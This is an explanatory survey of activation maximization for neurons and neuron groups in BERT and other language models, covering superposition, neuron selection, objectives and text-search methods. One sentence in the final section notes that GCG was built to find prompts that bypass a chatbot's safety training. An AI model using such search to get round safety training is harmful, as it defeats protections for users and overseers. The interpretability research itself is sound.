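# Activation Maximization for Groups of Neurons in Language Models: Recovering Known Words and Interpreting Failures

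## Neurons, word vectors and the idea of optimizing an input

Activation maximization is a way to study what the parts of a neural network respond to. A researcher picks one part of a trained network, usually one of the many numbers it computes between input and output, and searches for the input that makes this number as large as possible. Researchers hope that this input shows what the part does. If a number inside an image classifier peaks on a picture of stripes, it probably has something to do with stripes. The method comes from research on image models, where people can look at the result. The result is harder to read in language models, but a researcher can check the method by choosing a set of numbers that should stand for a particular word and seeing whether the search recovers that word.

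### From text to activations

Before a language model processes text, software splits the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. BERT, which Google published in 2018 and on which researchers have tried the check most fully, has a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens. Each token starts as a one-hot vector, a list of 30,522 numbers that are all 0 except for a 1 at the token's place in the vocabulary. Multiplying this vector by a learned table selects one row, the token's *embedding*, which in BERT is a vector of 768 numbers. Tokens with similar meanings tend to have embeddings that are close together. BERT then adds two more vectors to the embedding, one for the token's position in the text and one for the segment of text it belongs to.

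The sum passes through a stack of layers, twelve of them in the standard version of BERT. Each layer has two blocks. The attention block carries information between positions, so that the vector for "bank" can pick up something from "river" a few words earlier. The feed-forward block works on each position separately. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write it, without its constant terms, as

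$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = g(x\,W_{in})\,W_{out}$$

where $x$ is the vector at one position, $W_{in}$ and $W_{out}$ are tables of learned weights, and $g$ is a simple non-linear function that acts on each number by itself, for instance by replacing negative numbers with zero. The model adds the output to the vector that came in. Each token therefore has a running total that grows from layer to layer, which the literature calls the residual stream.

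The word "neuron" can refer to two different parts of a language model. Ferrando and colleagues reserve it for the hidden units of the feed-forward block, which are the values right after $g$. A language model with 6.9 billion weights has about 524,000 of them. Other researchers use it for one coordinate of a layer's output vector. Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) do this in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*. They count 9,216 neurons, 768 in each of 12 layers, and read their values just before the layer's final normalization. In both usages, a neuron's *activation* is the value it takes on a given input.

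The choice matters because of an argument in *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). If someone rotated the vectors passed between layers and adjusted the weights on either side to undo the rotation, the model would compute exactly the same outputs, but every coordinate would be a different mixture of the old ones. So there is no particular reason to expect coordinate 225 to mean anything. Inside the feed-forward block, a rotation before $g$ cannot be undone after it, because $g$ acts on each number separately. Hidden units thus have what Elhage and colleagues call a privileged basis, which encourages meaningful properties to line up with single units but does not guarantee it. BERT's output coordinates mostly lack such a basis, although normalization singles out the axes a little by multiplying each coordinate by its own learned factor.

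Many newer models use gated feed-forward blocks, in which a neuron's value is the product of two parts that can each be positive or negative. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), who built a tool for inspecting such neurons, found that the four combinations of signs sometimes have quite different functions. A search for the largest positive value would show only some of these combinations.

### Climbing towards the best input

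Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, gave activation maximization its name. They reasoned that the pattern to which a unit responds most could be "a good first-order representation" of what the unit does. The obvious way to find such a pattern is to go through a dataset and keep the examples with the highest activation. That leaves the researcher to decide how many examples to keep, what they have in common, and which part of each one mattered. Erhan and colleagues dropped the restriction to existing examples and posed an optimization problem instead:

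$$x^* = \arg\max_{\|x\|=\rho} h_{ij}(\theta, x)$$

Here $h_{ij}$ is the activation of unit $i$ in layer $j$, $\theta$ are the network's weights and $x$ is the input. The condition $\|x\|=\rho$ fixes the size of the input. Without it, the search could often raise the activation just by scaling $x$ up.

The search starts from random pixels. At each step the computer works out the gradient, which gives for every pixel the change in activation that a slight change in the pixel would cause. It then moves all the pixels a little in the direction that raises the activation:

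$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\frac{\partial h_{ij}}{\partial x}$$

with $\eta$ setting the size of the step. Erhan and colleagues rescaled the image after every step and went on until the activation stopped growing by much. Training a network uses the same kind of arithmetic, but, as Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, point out, training changes the weights, whereas here the weights stay frozen and the input changes. They compare the method to a classic experiment of 1959, in which David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found a neuron in a cat's visual cortex that fired for a bar of light at certain positions and angles.

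Gradient ascent can end at a local maximum instead of the global one. Erhan and colleagues therefore ran it from nine random starting points, on small networks trained on handwritten digits and patches of natural photographs. To their surprise, most of the runs produced roughly the same pattern. They also fed each optimized pattern back into the network and found that it mainly activated its target unit.

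Larger image networks were harder to work with. In *Feature Visualization* (2017), Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert studied GoogLeNet, an image classifier. The paper's title has become another name for the method. Their unconstrained searches produced noisy images that the network still responded to strongly, and they needed extra constraints to get anything recognizable. They still preferred optimizing to collecting examples, because it separates what causes an activation from what merely accompanies the cause in the data. The same problem arises with text. If every passage on some topic in a collection is in French, no one can tell from the collection whether a neuron responds to the topic or to the language.

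This kind of search is harder with text because words are discrete. As Bäuerle and Wexler point out in *What does BERT dream of?*, a pixel can change gradually from green to red, but there is no gradual path from the word "green" to the word "red". Embeddings are continuous, so a computer can move an embedding in small steps. But the vocabulary occupies only 30,522 points in a 768-dimensional space, and a search that moves freely will almost always stop at a vector that matches no token. Researchers can force the search back to real tokens, as Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) did in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, one of the first attempts on text. Or they can let the search end anywhere and then find the nearest word, as Baeumel and colleagues did. Neither approach has made the method routine. In February 2026, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins still described it in *ADAPT*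 as underexplored for language models because text is discrete.

### Why one neuron is rarely enough

Even a perfect search would often return something confusing, because many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. In other cases the mixture appears only at lower activations. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) describes a hidden unit in the model Pythia-12B that responds almost only to phrases like "for example" when its activation is above 5, although many other prompts can bring it up to 5. A search for the maximum would find the "example" phrases and miss the other prompts.

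The leading explanation is *superposition*, in which a network can represent more properties of its input than it has neurons. Elhage and colleagues showed this in a miniature network that had to store five properties in two dimensions. When the properties were present most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five, as directions arranged like the corners of a pentagon. These directions overlap, so when one property is present, its neighbors also appear faintly present. But rare properties seldom occur together, so the overlap causes little error. Spaces with more dimensions can hold far more properties this way, because the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Each neuron then partly represents several properties,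 and each property is spread over several neurons. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook treatment, adds that rare properties are the best suited to superposition and that frequent ones may need directions with less overlap. If the same holds for words, an uncommon word is less likely than a common one to have neurons of its own.

Superposition may not be the only cause of neurons with several meanings. Bricken and colleagues illustrate this with a single neuron that is either on or off and four equally likely situations, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model can predict A's token with certainty, but in the other situations three tokens remain equally likely, so the average loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.8$. If the neuron fires for both A and B, two tokens are equally likely in every situation, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx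 0.7$. Training lowers the loss, so it favors the neuron with two meanings.

A group of neurons can sometimes identify a phrase more reliably than any one of its members. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for neurons that respond to two-word expressions such as "social security", whose meaning differs from that of the separate words. They found three in the same layer that fire for "social security" and mostly stay quiet when only one of its words appears. Each also fires for many unrelated inputs, potentially more strongly than for the phrase. But these inputs differ from neuron to neuron, and the sum of the three activations separated the phrase almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens in the data. Maximizing any one of these neurons could easily return something irrelevant, while maximizing the sum has a much better chance of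 returning the phrase. However, Gurnee and colleagues measured the separation on real text, and it may not hold for an optimizer that moves freely among embeddings, which can reach inputs that no text contains.

A group of neurons is a special case of a *direction*, a weighted combination of neurons that researchers treat as one quantity. In a group, every member has the same weight and all other neurons have zero weight. Much recent work trains a second network to find useful directions, but some researchers still favor studying single hidden units. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that about a hundred of these units are enough to control a model's behavior on a standard test of subject–verb agreement. This result is about hidden units, so it gives little support for studying the output coordinates that Baeumel and colleagues call neurons.

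### Three meanings of "encoded"

The claim that some neurons encode a word can mean at least three things, which can be distinguished using the example of a smoke alarm in a kitchen. In this example, burning toast stands for the word, and the reading of the alarm's sensor stands for the activation.

Toast is *decodable* if someone who sees only the reading can work out that toast is burning. The reading does not have to be high. If toast always gives 40, frying bacon 70 and steam 20, someone who sees 40 can tell that toast is burning. Researchers usually test whether a word is decodable from neurons by training a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts from the activations whether the word is present.

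The sensor is *selective* for toast if toast raises the reading more than other things do. This sensor isn't selective for toast, because bacon gives a higher reading of 70, but toast is still perfectly decodable from the reading.

The sensor's reading is *causally used* if changing it changes how the alarm responds to toast. For example, holding the reading at zero would keep the siren silent while the toast burns. If someone has cut the wire to the siren, the reading has no effect on it, however selective the sensor is. To test for causal use in a model, we can overwrite the activations and see whether the model treats the word differently.

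One neuron can meet all three descriptions. Gurnee and colleagues used a probe to find a neuron whose activation showed whether a text was French, saw that it fired almost only on French, and then fixed its activation at zero. In their smallest model, with 70 million weights, this raised the prediction loss on French text by 8% on average and barely changed the loss on other languages. In a model about a hundred times larger, removing one such neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%, so a single neuron can have little causal effect even when it fits the other two descriptions well. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that it is extremely difficult to prove that a neuron responds to only one thing, and theirs also fired on French names in non-French text.

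### The recovery test

We can feed BERT a word such as "hilltop" and record the neurons that respond most strongly, perhaps 250 of them. We then start from a random input and adjust it step by step until the average activation of those neurons stops rising. If the resulting vector is closer to the embedding of "hilltop" than to that of any other token in the vocabulary, the search has recovered the word. Baeumel and colleagues did this for 100 words and recovered 67 in one of their two best settings. They conjectured that, for the rest, the neurons "simply did not encode the target word".

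That would be valuable to know, but a failed search may not establish it. The neurons that respond most to "hilltop" may respond even more to something else, as the sensor does to bacon. The word could then be decodable from them even though the search finds something different. The search may also have stopped at a lower peak, or at a vector so far from all real words that the nearest one is uninformative. The question is therefore what we can conclude about the neurons from a failed search, and in which of the three senses of "encoded".

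## Choosing the neurons and the quantity to maximize

A search can maximize only one number, so finding out what a group of neurons encodes requires choosing which neurons to include and how to combine their activations. Both choices affect which word the search finds, even if the search works perfectly.

### Neurons that a word excites

To form their groups, Baeumel and colleagues fed every word in BERT's vocabulary through the model on its own and recorded the activations. For a target word $w$, their *absolute* rule takes the $k$ neurons with the highest activations $a^{abs}_{w,i}$, with $k$ set to 10, 100, 250 or 450. Even the largest groups contain only about 5% of the 9,216 neurons. Their *relative* rule first divides each activation by the neuron's own maximum:

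$$a^{rel}_{w,i} = \frac{a^{abs}_{w,i}}{a^{max}_i}$$

Here $a^{max}_i$ is the highest activation of neuron $i$ on any vocabulary word. Elsewhere in the paper, Baeumel and colleagues link $a^{max}_i$ to the optimized input instead, which would make it about thirty times larger on average. But they optimized inputs for only 924 single neurons, so only the vocabulary maximum could have been available for all 9,216.

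Dividing by each neuron's maximum activation over the vocabulary helps with neurons that are high for every word. Suppose "hilltop" gives one neuron an activation of 3 and another 0.9. The absolute rule ranks the first neuron higher. If the neurons' maximums are 6 and 1, their relative scores are 0.5 and 0.9, and the order reverses. However, the relative rule lowers the rank of a habitually high neuron only if some word activates it much more strongly than the target does. A neuron that stays between 2.8 and 3.1 for the whole vocabulary scores at least 0.9 for every word, so the rule can still select it. Subtracting each neuron's average over the vocabulary would lower that neuron's score, but Baeumel and colleagues tried only the absolute and relative rules.

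BERT has coordinates that are extreme for almost every word. Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, found two of them, numbers 308 and 381, in the same version of BERT. Up to 95% of the tokens in a sample of Wikipedia text had abnormally large values there. Disabling both coordinates in every layer raised the model's prediction loss from 2.30 to 4.53, while disabling random pairs raised it only to 2.31. The model uses these coordinates, but they are not selective for any particular word. Since Baeumel and colleagues count a coordinate separately in each layer, two such coordinates could take up most of a group of ten.

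How often this happened is uncertain. Kovaleva and colleagues measured the values after each layer's final normalization, which contributes to the extremes, whereas Baeumel and colleagues measured them before it. The sign also matters, because a large negative value would keep a neuron out of a group of high activations. *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings* (2020) reports that one coordinate of BERT holds the lowest value in 96.6% of the vectors.

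Newer models have such coordinates as well. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, found between 4 and 38 of them in the last layer of each of eight language models. In most of these models, these coordinates push the prediction towards frequent words. Pythia-12B predicted "the" most often when every other last-layer coordinate was set to zero. Selecting neurons by absolute activation in these models risks picking much the same few coordinates for every target word.

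Whatever denominator relative selection uses, nearly every group of 250 neurons must contain some that respond more to a word other than the target. Ignoring ties, each neuron responds most to one word, so at most 9,216 of BERT's 30,522 words can be any neuron's top word, and at most 36 can be the top word of 250 neurons. The group's *average* response may still be highest for the target, but the selection doesn't guarantee it.

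The selection step compares how neurons respond to one word, whereas the search keeps the chosen neurons fixed and compares inputs. The two steps therefore differ, though Baeumel and colleagues concede that it may look circular to pick neurons by their response to a word and then check whether they lead back to it. The selection also assumes that a word is encoded where activations are high. It would leave out a neuron that is inactive only for "hilltop", even though that neuron would carry a lot of information about the word.

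### Groups found without a target word

Another approach is to group neurons that tend to be active together. Poerner and colleagues did this with a recurrent network, which reads a sentence one word at a time and updates a set of hidden units after each word. Each unit's activation levels off at 1, and a search can reach that limit so easily that maximizing a single unit barely tests the search. The researchers therefore measured how strongly the units' activations correlated on short phrases and merged the units into clusters step by step. They based the distance between two clusters on the least correlated pair of units, one from each cluster, which keeps out units that correlate with only some of a cluster's members. Then they maximized each cluster's mean activation.

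Each unit belongs to exactly one of these clusters. The word groups in BERT must overlap, because 100 groups of 250 neurons have 25,000 members in total, drawn from 9,216 neurons. If the model stores words in superposition, we should expect overlap, and separate clusters would miss it. Clusters also have no target word, so there is no right answer to compare the result with. Poerner and colleagues compared search methods by the activation each one reached.

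Matrix factorization allows groups to overlap and gives their members different weights. It approximates a large table of activations by the product of two smaller ones, one giving each neuron's weight in each group and the other giving how strongly each group is present in each input. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) used it to reduce the hundreds of channels in an image network's layer to a few groups, which applied only to the image they came from. The paper also cautions that any grouping loses information.

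Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, applied a related factorization to the hidden units of language models, using many sentences at once. Their groups for the seven days of the week shared a core of neurons, and each day also had some neurons of its own. In GPT-2 Large, amplifying the shared core raised the model's next-word scores for all seven days by between 4.7 and 6.0. Amplifying Thursday's own neurons raised the score for "Thursday" by 4.5 and changed the other days' scores by between −1.7 and +0.6.

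This suggests that a recovery test could go wrong if the neurons that "Thursday" excites most are largely the shared ones. An input that maximizes them could just as well be "Friday", since the neurons that tell the days apart may be less active and be left out. However, Shafran and colleagues measured the effect on the model's next word, and different neurons could separate "Thursday" from "Friday" as input words.

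Their groups are learned directions, as are the latents of a *sparse autoencoder*. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of directions, only a few of which are active at any time. Each direction is one *latent*. Researchers usually train the autoencoder first and work out afterwards what its latents respond to, rather than choosing a latent to stand for a word.

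### The mean as a single direction

If $I$ is a group of $k$ neurons and $a$ the list of all 9,216 activations, the mean that Baeumel and colleagues maximized is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i\in I} a_i = a\cdot v, \qquad v_i = \begin{cases} 1/k & \text{if } i \in I\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

So maximizing the mean is the same as maximizing the activation along the direction $v$. The sum is $k$ times the mean, so the same input maximizes both. Neither depends on how the activation is distributed among the neurons in the group. For two neurons, the activations (1, 1), (2, 0) and (5, −3) all have a mean of 1.

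Adding neurons can give sensible results. In *Feature Visualization*, adding a neuron for black-and-white images to a neuron for mosaics produced a black-and-white mosaic. But random directions made sense less often than single neurons, and the paper admits to having "almost no clue" how to select meaningful ones.

A high mean can also come from a few members that are far more active than any word makes them. Baeumel and colleagues report the mean activation of their groups on the target word and on the optimized input:

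| Selection | Neurons in group | Target word | Optimized input | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 10 | 1.68 | 13.27 | 7.9 |
| Absolute | 100 | 1.07 | 3.32 | 3.1 |
| Absolute | 250 | 0.88 | 2.01 | 2.3 |
| Absolute | 450 | 0.77 | 1.49 | 1.9 |
| Relative | 10 | 1.07 | 8.94 | 8.3 |
| Relative | 100 | 0.87 | 2.40 | 2.8 |
| Relative | 250 | 0.77 | 1.48 | 1.9 |
| Relative | 450 | 0.69 | 1.16 | 1.7 |

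For every group size, the search found inputs that activated the neurons much more, on average, than the target word did. Recovering the target meant only that it was the closest word to such an input. The ratio of the activation on the found input to that on the target falls as groups grow, presumably because it is hard to push hundreds of neurons beyond their usual range at once.

These averages do not show whether the excess is spread across the group. In the relative groups of 250, the activations add up to about 370 for the optimized input and 193 for the target. The ten top-ranked neurons in such a group also form the group of ten, and on their own they can reach a total of 89, against 11 for the target. These ten neurons could therefore supply almost half of the excess.

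The averages also don't show whether another word produces a higher mean response than the target. Baeumel and colleagues had recorded the response to every word, so they could have ranked the whole vocabulary by each group's mean without running a search. If another word ranks first, a search that returns it has worked correctly.

### Asking all the neurons to respond

One remedy is to maximize the *minimum*, the activation of the least active neuron in the group, so that a few very active neurons cannot make up for the rest. But the gradient of the minimum depends on one neuron at a time, so in a group of 250, each step works to increase a single neuron's activation and may undo earlier increases in others. A neuron unrelated to the word can also hold back the search.

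Researchers looked for a compromise in 2024, when they tried to find a text that would excite two sparse autoencoder latents in GPT-2 Small at the same token. One latent responded to text about legalization and the other to Wonder Woman. Writing such a text by hand failed. In a sentence about Wonder Woman campaigning for cannabis that ended in "Wonder-weed", one latent responded to "Wonder-" and the other to "weed". The researchers tried maximizing the sum, the minimum and the maximum of the two activations, $a$ and $b$, before they settled on the $L_{0.1}$ combination:

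$$\left(\max(a+c,\,0)^{0.1} + \max(b+c,\,0)^{0.1}\right)^{10}$$

The constant $c$ keeps the gradient nonzero when an activation is slightly negative, and the cut-off at zero stops a very negative activation from ruling out an otherwise promising text. The small exponent makes the score higher when the activations are balanced. With $c=0$, activations of 5 and 5 score 5,120, while 10 and 0 score only 10, although both pairs have the same sum. Unlike the minimum, the score also increases when the stronger activation rises: 20 and 4 score about 9,500, well above 5 and 5. The search did find text that strongly excited both latents at one token, but neither latent reached the level it could reach alone. The researchers also had to remove nearly all of the pressure towards fluent text that is part of their search method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization.

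Cardoso and colleagues adopted the combination for pairs of latents in Gemma 2 2B. For one latent that responds to Marvel films and one that responds to magnets, they found a text containing "Stark magnet", which fits both because Tony Stark is a Marvel character. They succeeded when one latent responded to particular tokens and the other to a broad context. Some pairs could not be active together, such as when each needed a different token at the same position. Failing to activate two latents together can therefore reflect a conflict between them, even if each encodes something clear. A group of 250 neurons can contain many more conflicts, and neither experiment tested more than two latents at once.

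### Matching the word's own pattern

The sum, the minimum and the $L_{0.1}$ combination all treat more activation as better. The alternative is to record the activations that the word produces and look for an input that reproduces them. The simplest version maximizes the dot product $h\cdot v$, where $v$ is the recorded pattern and $h$ the pattern that the current input produces. This is still a direction, with each neuron weighted by its response to the word, so an input can still score well by exciting a few neurons strongly. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), a study of an image network, therefore multiplies it by a measure of similarity in shape:

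$$(h\cdot v)\left(\frac{h\cdot v}{\|h\|\,\|v\|}\right)^n$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two patterns. It is 1 when they have the same proportions and 0 when they are perpendicular, and a larger $n$ gives it more influence.

A stricter version minimizes the squared difference between the two patterns, so that activations above the recorded ones also count as errors. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, applied this to the complete last-layer vectors of GPT-2. They worked through a text one position at a time, adjusting an embedding until the model's output came close to the recorded vector. Then they tried the nearest real tokens in order and kept the first that reproduced the vector. They recovered 66.9% of ten-token texts exactly with up to 2,000 candidates per position, and 97.5% with up to 10,000 candidates and twice as many steps.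 Most of the errors were common function words, whose embeddings lie close together. These rates are not comparable with the share of BERT groups whose target was the single nearest word, because this method may test thousands of tokens.

There is also a mathematical reason to expect matching to work. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that in GPT-type models with randomly initialized weights and ordinary training, the probability that two different texts produce the same final vector is zero, so the complete vector determines the text. The proof does not cover BERT, in which every position can draw on later words as well as earlier ones, and it does not cover a selection of 250 neurons.

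### Four neurons and two words

A small example shows how activations can determine a word completely even though another word maximizes them. Let inputs be points on the unit circle. There are two words, the target at (1, 0) and another at (0.6, 0.8). Each neuron has two weights, one per coordinate, and its activation is the weighted sum of the coordinates.

| Neuron | Weights | Activation on target | Activation on other word |
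|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1.5) | 1.0 | 1.80 |
| B | (1, 1) | 1.0 | 1.40 |
| C | (0.5, −1) | 0.5 | −0.50 |
| D | (0.4, −2) | 0.4 | −1.36 |

Absolute selection with $k=2$ picks A and B, the neurons that the target excites most. Their mean activation has weights (1, 1.25), so the input of length 1 that maximizes it is about (0.62, 0.78). This is almost exactly the other word, so the search returns the wrong word. That input is the true maximum, so the error doesn't come from stopping at a lower peak. Maximizing the minimum of the two activations instead moves the optimum only to (0.71, 0.71), which is still closest to the other word. No quantity that grows with both activations can rank the target first, because the other word excites both A and B more than the target does.

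With all four neurons, the summed weights are (2.9, −0.5) and the optimum is about (0.99, −0.17), very close to the target. C and D respond only weakly to the target, but they greatly lower the other word's total. Larger groups may do better in BERT for a similar reason, since they include neurons that the target excites less but that its competitors excite even less.

Relative selection with $k=2$ picks C and D, because the target is the top word for both. The optimum is (0.29, −0.96). The target is the nearer of the two words, so it counts as recovered, but its cosine similarity to the optimum is only 0.29. In a larger vocabulary, another word could easily be closer.

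Weighting the four neurons by the target's own pattern (1, 1, 0.5, 0.4) is worse than weighting them equally. With the pattern weights, both words score 2.41 to two decimal places, because A and B again get the largest weights. Multiplying by the cosine similarity ($n=1$) leaves the target at 2.41 and reduces the other word to 1.38.

Matching by squared difference recovers the target from A and B alone. The target gives both neurons an activation of 1, and the equations $x + 1.5y = 1$ and $x + y = 1$ have the single solution (1, 0). So the target was decodable from these two neurons, even though maximizing them led to the other word. But matching works equally well with any two of the four neurons, including C and D, because each pair gives two equations that fix the two coordinates. Matching can therefore recover a word from neurons that have no special connection to it. It is more useful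 as a control, because if matching recovers a word that maximizing doesn't, the word must have been decodable from the group.

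## Searching for the input that excites the neurons

After choosing a group of neurons and a quantity to maximize, a researcher still needs a search method that works on discrete text. Early methods allowed inputs that weren't real text during the search, then converted the result to real text at the end. Most methods since 2023 try only real texts, and the newest one trains a language model to write them.

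### Moving freely among embeddings

Let $f(E)$ be the quantity to maximize when the model receives the embeddings $E = [e_1 \dots e_T]$, one for each token. The simplest search adjusts the embeddings by gradient ascent, as image researchers adjust pixels. Baeumel and colleagues searched BERT's inputs this way. The possible values of $E$ include the embeddings of every text of $T$ tokens, so the maximum of $f$ is at least as high as its value for any of those texts. But the search may end at vectors that don't match any text. When Poerner and colleagues tried this method in 2018, the optimized vectors had an average cosine similarity of only 0.24 to the nearest word's embedding. Replacing each vector with its nearest word gave texts that excited the neurons less than the best passages from a corpus did.

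*Language Model Features*, a set of experiments on GPT-2 and Llama, argues that a low cosine need not mean that the search has failed, because cosines shrink as the number of dimensions grows. Cosines between unrelated vectors do shrink in this way. In the 1,024 dimensions that Poerner and colleagues used, the best match among 10,000 random vectors would have a cosine of about 0.12. A value of 0.24 is better than chance, but still far from the value of 1 that an exact match with a word would give.

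A more direct check in the same experiments was to run the smallest GPT-2 on each of its 50,257 tokens, which takes about two seconds and shows with certainty which single token excites a neuron most. For the first four coordinates of the first layer's output, these tokens were "Pwr", "Claud", "Peb" and "View". Gradient search on the embeddings instead returned "for", "im", "G" and "$". On Llama, the gradient search gave the same words for eight neurons whether or not the model had been trained. For neurons 0, 1 and 2, it returned the markers for an unknown word, the start of a text and the end of a text, which are entries 0, 1 and 2 of Llama's vocabulary. That looks like an artifact of the search or of the conversion back to tokens.

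### Mixtures of words

A text of $T$ tokens can also be written as a table $X$ of one-hot rows, one row per token, so that its embeddings are $E = XM$, where $M$ is the model's embedding table. Poerner and colleagues tried adjusting $X$ instead of $E$. If the entries of $X$ can take any value, some become very large or negative, and the input might contain minus three times the word "dog". A softmax prevents this by turning each row $x_t$ into positive weights that add up to 1:

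$$p_t = \mathrm{softmax}(x_t), \qquad E = PM$$

Each position now holds a weighted average of real embeddings. Language models are not linear, so an average can excite a neuron more than any single word in it does, which would be impossible if the activation were a linear function of the embedding. The search may then settle on such an average, and the word with the largest weight may be a poor choice by itself.

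The Gumbel-softmax adds random noise and a temperature $\tau$ that falls during the search:

$$p^{gbl}_t = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\log p_t + g_t}{\tau}\right), \qquad g_{t,v} = -\log(-\log u), \quad u \sim \mathcal{U}(0,1)$$

Suppose three words have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Without the noise, a temperature of 1 leaves these weights unchanged, and a temperature of 0.1 changes them to about 0.994, 0.006 and 0.0001. So the search starts with broad mixtures and ends close to single words. The noise varies which word gets the largest weight, in proportion to the original weights, so the word that started at 0.3 gets the largest weight in 30% of the draws.

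Poerner and colleagues compared these methods on Imaginet, a small model trained on 566,435 image captions. One half predicts the next word of a caption, and the other predicts visual features of the scene. The researchers maximized the activation of 160 randomly chosen neurons in the output layers, one at a time, and the mean activation of each cluster of hidden units. Unlike free embeddings, free weights and the plain softmax, the Gumbel-softmax found texts that beat corpus search, in both halves of the model and for both single neurons and clusters.

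For the neuron that predicts "race", the corpus passage with the highest activation was "finish line at a horse", at 9.45. The Gumbel-softmax reached 13.32 with "horsed horseback motocycles enthusiast they" (the misspelling comes from the model's vocabulary). The neuron thus responds to motorbikes as well as horses, which the corpus passage did not show.

### How a search can discard the best word

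This success did not carry over to BERT. Bäuerle and Wexler started each search from one of the ten sentences in a large corpus that excited the neuron most. In one successful run, the activation rose from 0.0436 to 0.0570. Other runs never got back to their starting activation. Letting only one word change helped, but the search still did not always find a word that produced a high activation.

With only one position open, Bäuerle and Wexler could find the best token by trying every token in the vocabulary there. For one neuron, it was "hands". The search gave "hands" a very low weight early on and could not recover it as the temperature fell. By the end, the search had left only the word pieces "pile", "gas" and "gles" as candidates, and none of them excited the neuron much.

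The derivative of the softmax helps explain why a discarded word rarely returns. At temperature 1 and without noise, the gradient for the score $x_v$ of word $v$ is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_v} = p_v\Big(g_v - \sum_u p_u\, g_u\Big), \qquad g_v = M_v\cdot\nabla_{e} f$$

where $M_v$ is the word's embedding and $\nabla_e f$ is the gradient at the current mixture. The bracket is positive if more of $v$ would help more than the average word in the mixture. But the whole expression is multiplied by $p_v$, the word's current weight. At the same advantage, a word with a weight of 0.0001 moves a thousand times more slowly than one with a weight of 0.1. Gumbel noise would put such a word on top in only one draw out of 10,000, and the formula that Bäuerle and Wexler give contains the temperature but no noise.

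The bracket can also be wrong for a word because it depends on the gradient at the mixture, which may be a poor guide to the word's effect alone. Bäuerle and Wexler found a neuron that the word "for" excited strongly, but none of the words they displayed with the most similar embeddings came close to the top thirty. If a search approached "for" through its neighbors, the activation would barely rise until the search reached the word itself.

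The search was at fault in these cases, because it missed a word that excited the neuron. The method still worked comparatively well when the goal was to reproduce the activations of a whole layer.

Trying every token avoids the problem for one-word inputs but becomes impractical for longer ones. At the speed of the GPT-2 experiment, trying every two-token input would take 28 hours, and every three-token input about 160 years. *Language Model Features* therefore also tries a greedy search, which fixes the best first token, then finds the best token to follow it, and so on. This search can find a text only if every shorter beginning of it also scores well. On GPT-2, it often got stuck on repetitions such as "Peb Peb Peb Peb".

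### Swapping one token at a time

Another approach starts from a real text and replaces its tokens one by one. The gradient is still useful here, as a forecast. If $t_i$ is the token at position $i$ and $e_i$ its embedding, the effect of putting $v$ there is roughly

$$f(t_{i\to v}) - f(t) \approx (M_v - M_{t_i})\cdot\nabla_{e_i} f$$

A single backward pass through the model gives this forecast for every token at every position. Researchers developed Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) in 2023 to find prompts that bypass a chatbot's safety training. GCG picks a position at random, draws candidates from the tokens with the best forecasts, runs the model on each candidate text, and keeps the best one.

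The forecast assumes that the activation changes linearly between two embeddings, which may be far apart, so it is often wrong. Cardoso and colleagues measured this in 2026 on sparse autoencoder latents in Gemma 2 2B. Among replacements drawn from the 1,024 with the best forecasts, those ranked near the top raised the activation barely more often than those near the bottom, although the largest gains came disproportionately from the top. Many good replacements had very poor forecasts, and most of these were punctuation and formatting tokens.

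GCG usually produces gibberish, because nothing in its objective favors ordinary language. Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), which Thompson and colleagues published in 2024, subtracts a penalty for unlikely text:

$$L_\lambda(t) = f(t) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1} H\big(m(t_{\le i}),\, t_{i+1}\big)$$

Here $m(t_{\le i})$ is the language model's prediction after the first tokens of the text, and $H$ is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that this prediction gave to the token that actually follows. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much fluency counts. No single value suits every neuron, so EPO keeps a population of texts and judges them by several values at once:

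1. Start with eight random texts of 12 tokens and eight values of $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 10.
2. For each text, use the gradient to list the 512 most promising tokens at every position.
3. Make 32 copies of each text, each with one random position changed to a random token from that position's list.
4. For each value of $\lambda$, keep the copy with the highest $L_\lambda$, and return to step 2.

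Every 30 rounds, the search restarts, keeping only the text that is best for a randomly chosen $\lambda$. This is meant to free the search from a local maximum. With one text and $\lambda = 0$, the method is the same as GCG. A full run of 300 rounds tests 76,800 texts, which took about 200 seconds on one graphics processor.

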